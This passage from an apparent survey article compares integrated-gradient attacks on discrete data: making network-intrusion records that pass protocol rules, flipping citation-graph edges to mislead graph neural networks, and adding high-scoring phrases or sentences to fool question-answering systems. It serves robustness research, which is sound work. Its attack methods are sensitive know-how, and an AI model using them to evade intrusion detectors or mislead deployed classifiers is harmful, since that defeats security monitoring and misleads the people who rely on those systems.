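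### Whether the altered record could exist

An altered row may describe a connection that could never occur. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) gives the example of a negative port number, which violates TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often attacks on NSL-KDD produce impossible rows. They ran seven attacks, including JSMA and the five older attacks, on rows that describe malicious traffic. They then rounded the yes-or-no columns and checked that:

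- each of these columns contained 0 or 1
- exactly one protocol column was 1
- the protocol allowed the row's service and connection status (the remote-login service SSH, for example, needs TCP).

For the worst attack, 80.3% of the altered rows were invalid. Carlini-Wagner had the lowest share of invalid rows, probably because rounding erases its tiny changes to category columns. Discarding the invalid rows reduced the measured severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.8%. Grini and colleagues write that FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD are less suitable because they tend to change every column. Against a convolutional network, these three attacks and DeepFool produced no valid rows.

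These figures could be too high or too low. The published filter does not check relationships between numerical columns, such as the count and error share described above, so it may accept some impossible rows. But discarding invalid rows after an attack underestimates an attacker who searches only among valid ones. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) uses a better test, learning the rules from the data and adjusting each adversarial example to satisfy them before measuring the model's accuracy.

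A valid row can still be useless to an attacker. *SoK* (2023) separates validity from coherence, which requires the altered traffic to still achieve the attacker's purpose. For example, reducing the number of connections might make a flood of requests look normal, but there would be too few requests left for the attack to work.

IUA changed fewer than five NSL-KDD columns on average, so it had fewer chances to break a rule, but the algorithm does not enforce the rules. Its average change of 0.27 is too small to switch a category. To produce valid records reliably, IUA would have to treat all the columns for one category as a single choice and update dependent columns together.

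### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them. In a citation graph, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. A graph neural network can predict a paper's topic from the words in that paper and in the papers linked to it. Each possible edge is either 0 (absent) or 1 (present), so an attacker can add or remove an edge but cannot change it slightly.

Wu and colleagues use IG because the gradient at 0 need not predict what happens when the value flips to 1. Their example is the ReLU function, max(x, 0). Its output rises by 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, but software usually gives its gradient at 0 as zero. Averaging the gradient over the whole flip solves this, because for a function f of one value,

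∫ f′(a) da, with a running from 0 to 1, = f(1) − f(0)

The integrated gradient therefore exactly equals the effect of the flip. But an attacker could find that effect with less computation by making the flip and running the model once more. IG saves time only when it scores many possible flips at once. In Cora-ML, a citation graph with 2,708 papers, testing every possible edge to one paper takes 2,707 forward passes, while IG with 20 points takes 40 queries.

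The scores are no longer exact when the flips are scored together. Wu and colleagues score possible additions using a reference in which every edge is present, so all the missing edges change together along the path. If the model's output is x1·x2 and both edges are absent, adding either one alone has no effect, but IG gives each a score of ½.

Wu and colleagues compared IG-JSMA with a version of JSMA that uses plain gradients, on 100 random nodes from each of three graphs. These include Citeseer, another citation graph, and Polblogs, which contains links between political blogs. The researchers retrained the network on each altered graph before testing it, so the attack affected training as well as the input. The table gives the share of nodes that the network still classified correctly.

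| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| IG-JSMA | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Across the three graphs, JSMA failed on 14 of 300 nodes and IG-JSMA failed on two. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of IG than the tests of IUA did, and it favours IG. However, both attacks succeeded almost every time, and IG-JSMA needs many gradients for each ranking.

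IG-JSMA's advantage over JSMA nearly disappeared when Wu and colleagues defended the network by removing edges between nodes with no features in common. On 40 Cora-ML nodes, accuracy was 77.5% under JSMA and 75.0% under IG-JSMA, a difference of one node. Accuracy fell further under FGSM (62.5%) and Nettack (60.0%), an earlier attack that chooses its changes one at a time.

Wu and colleagues chose those 40 nodes in the usual way: the ten the network classified most confidently, the ten it classified least confidently and 20 at random. Ngo, Alom and colleagues found in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) that this method overstates how often attacks succeed because it selects too few nodes with many edges. Attacks succeeded on only 5–28% of the best-connected nodes, even when the networks had no defence.

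Ngo and colleagues tested seven attacks on six graphs, but none of the attacks uses integrated gradients (IG). FGA, which uses plain gradients, had the best average rank on graphs where linked nodes do not tend to share a class. On graphs where they do, it had the second-best average rank but did poorly against defended networks. A new test of IG should include FGA and some well-connected nodes, and allow each attack the same number of queries.

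### Text

Words are discrete too, and changing one can alter the correct answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues used IG, with an empty question as the reference, to find which words affected a model's answer, and then wrote attacks by hand. They studied three systems, which answered questions about images, tables and passages of text.

The image system was 61.1% accurate, but much of each question had little effect on its answers. It kept more than half of its accuracy when the researchers deleted every word except "color", though it kept 44% of its accuracy even with empty questions. When they replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun, 75.6% of its originally correct answers stayed the same. These unchanged answers are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, because the prediction stays the same even though the meaning has changed.

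Mudrakarta and colleagues also added phrases that leave the meaning unchanged, such as "in not a lot of words". They built these phrases from words with high IG scores and compared them with control phrases, such as "tell me", whose words had low scores. In the systems' accuracy figures in the table, a question counts as correct only if the system answers it correctly with every phrase in the set.

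| Questions about | No added phrase | High-scoring phrases | Control phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 61.1% | 19.0% | 46.9% |
| Tables | 33.5% | 3.3% | 27.1% |

For tables, the comparison exaggerates the difference because it combines four high-scoring phrases but only two controls. Even so, accuracy was lower with a single high-scoring phrase (10.0–23.5%) than with a single control (29.5–32.3%). IG therefore found words that strongly affect the model, but the experiment does not show whether plain gradients would have found them too.

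For passages, the researchers examined 1,000 earlier attacks that tried to mislead a system by adding a sentence to the text. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time when the added sentence left out a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 60% of the time when it did not. Adding such words to the sentence made a few of the failed attacks succeed.

Later tests of IG on text are small. *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)* (2022) reports that replacing characters that had high IG scores with question marks lowered a model's confidence on many examples, but the scores came from only five examples per class. A newer attack, in *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024), ranks words by the model's attention weights and by how much the output changes when each word is removed, instead of using IG. For short questions, removal measures this change exactly and takes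 little compute. Testing each word of a ten-word question takes ten forward passes, compared with 40 queries for IG with 20 points.
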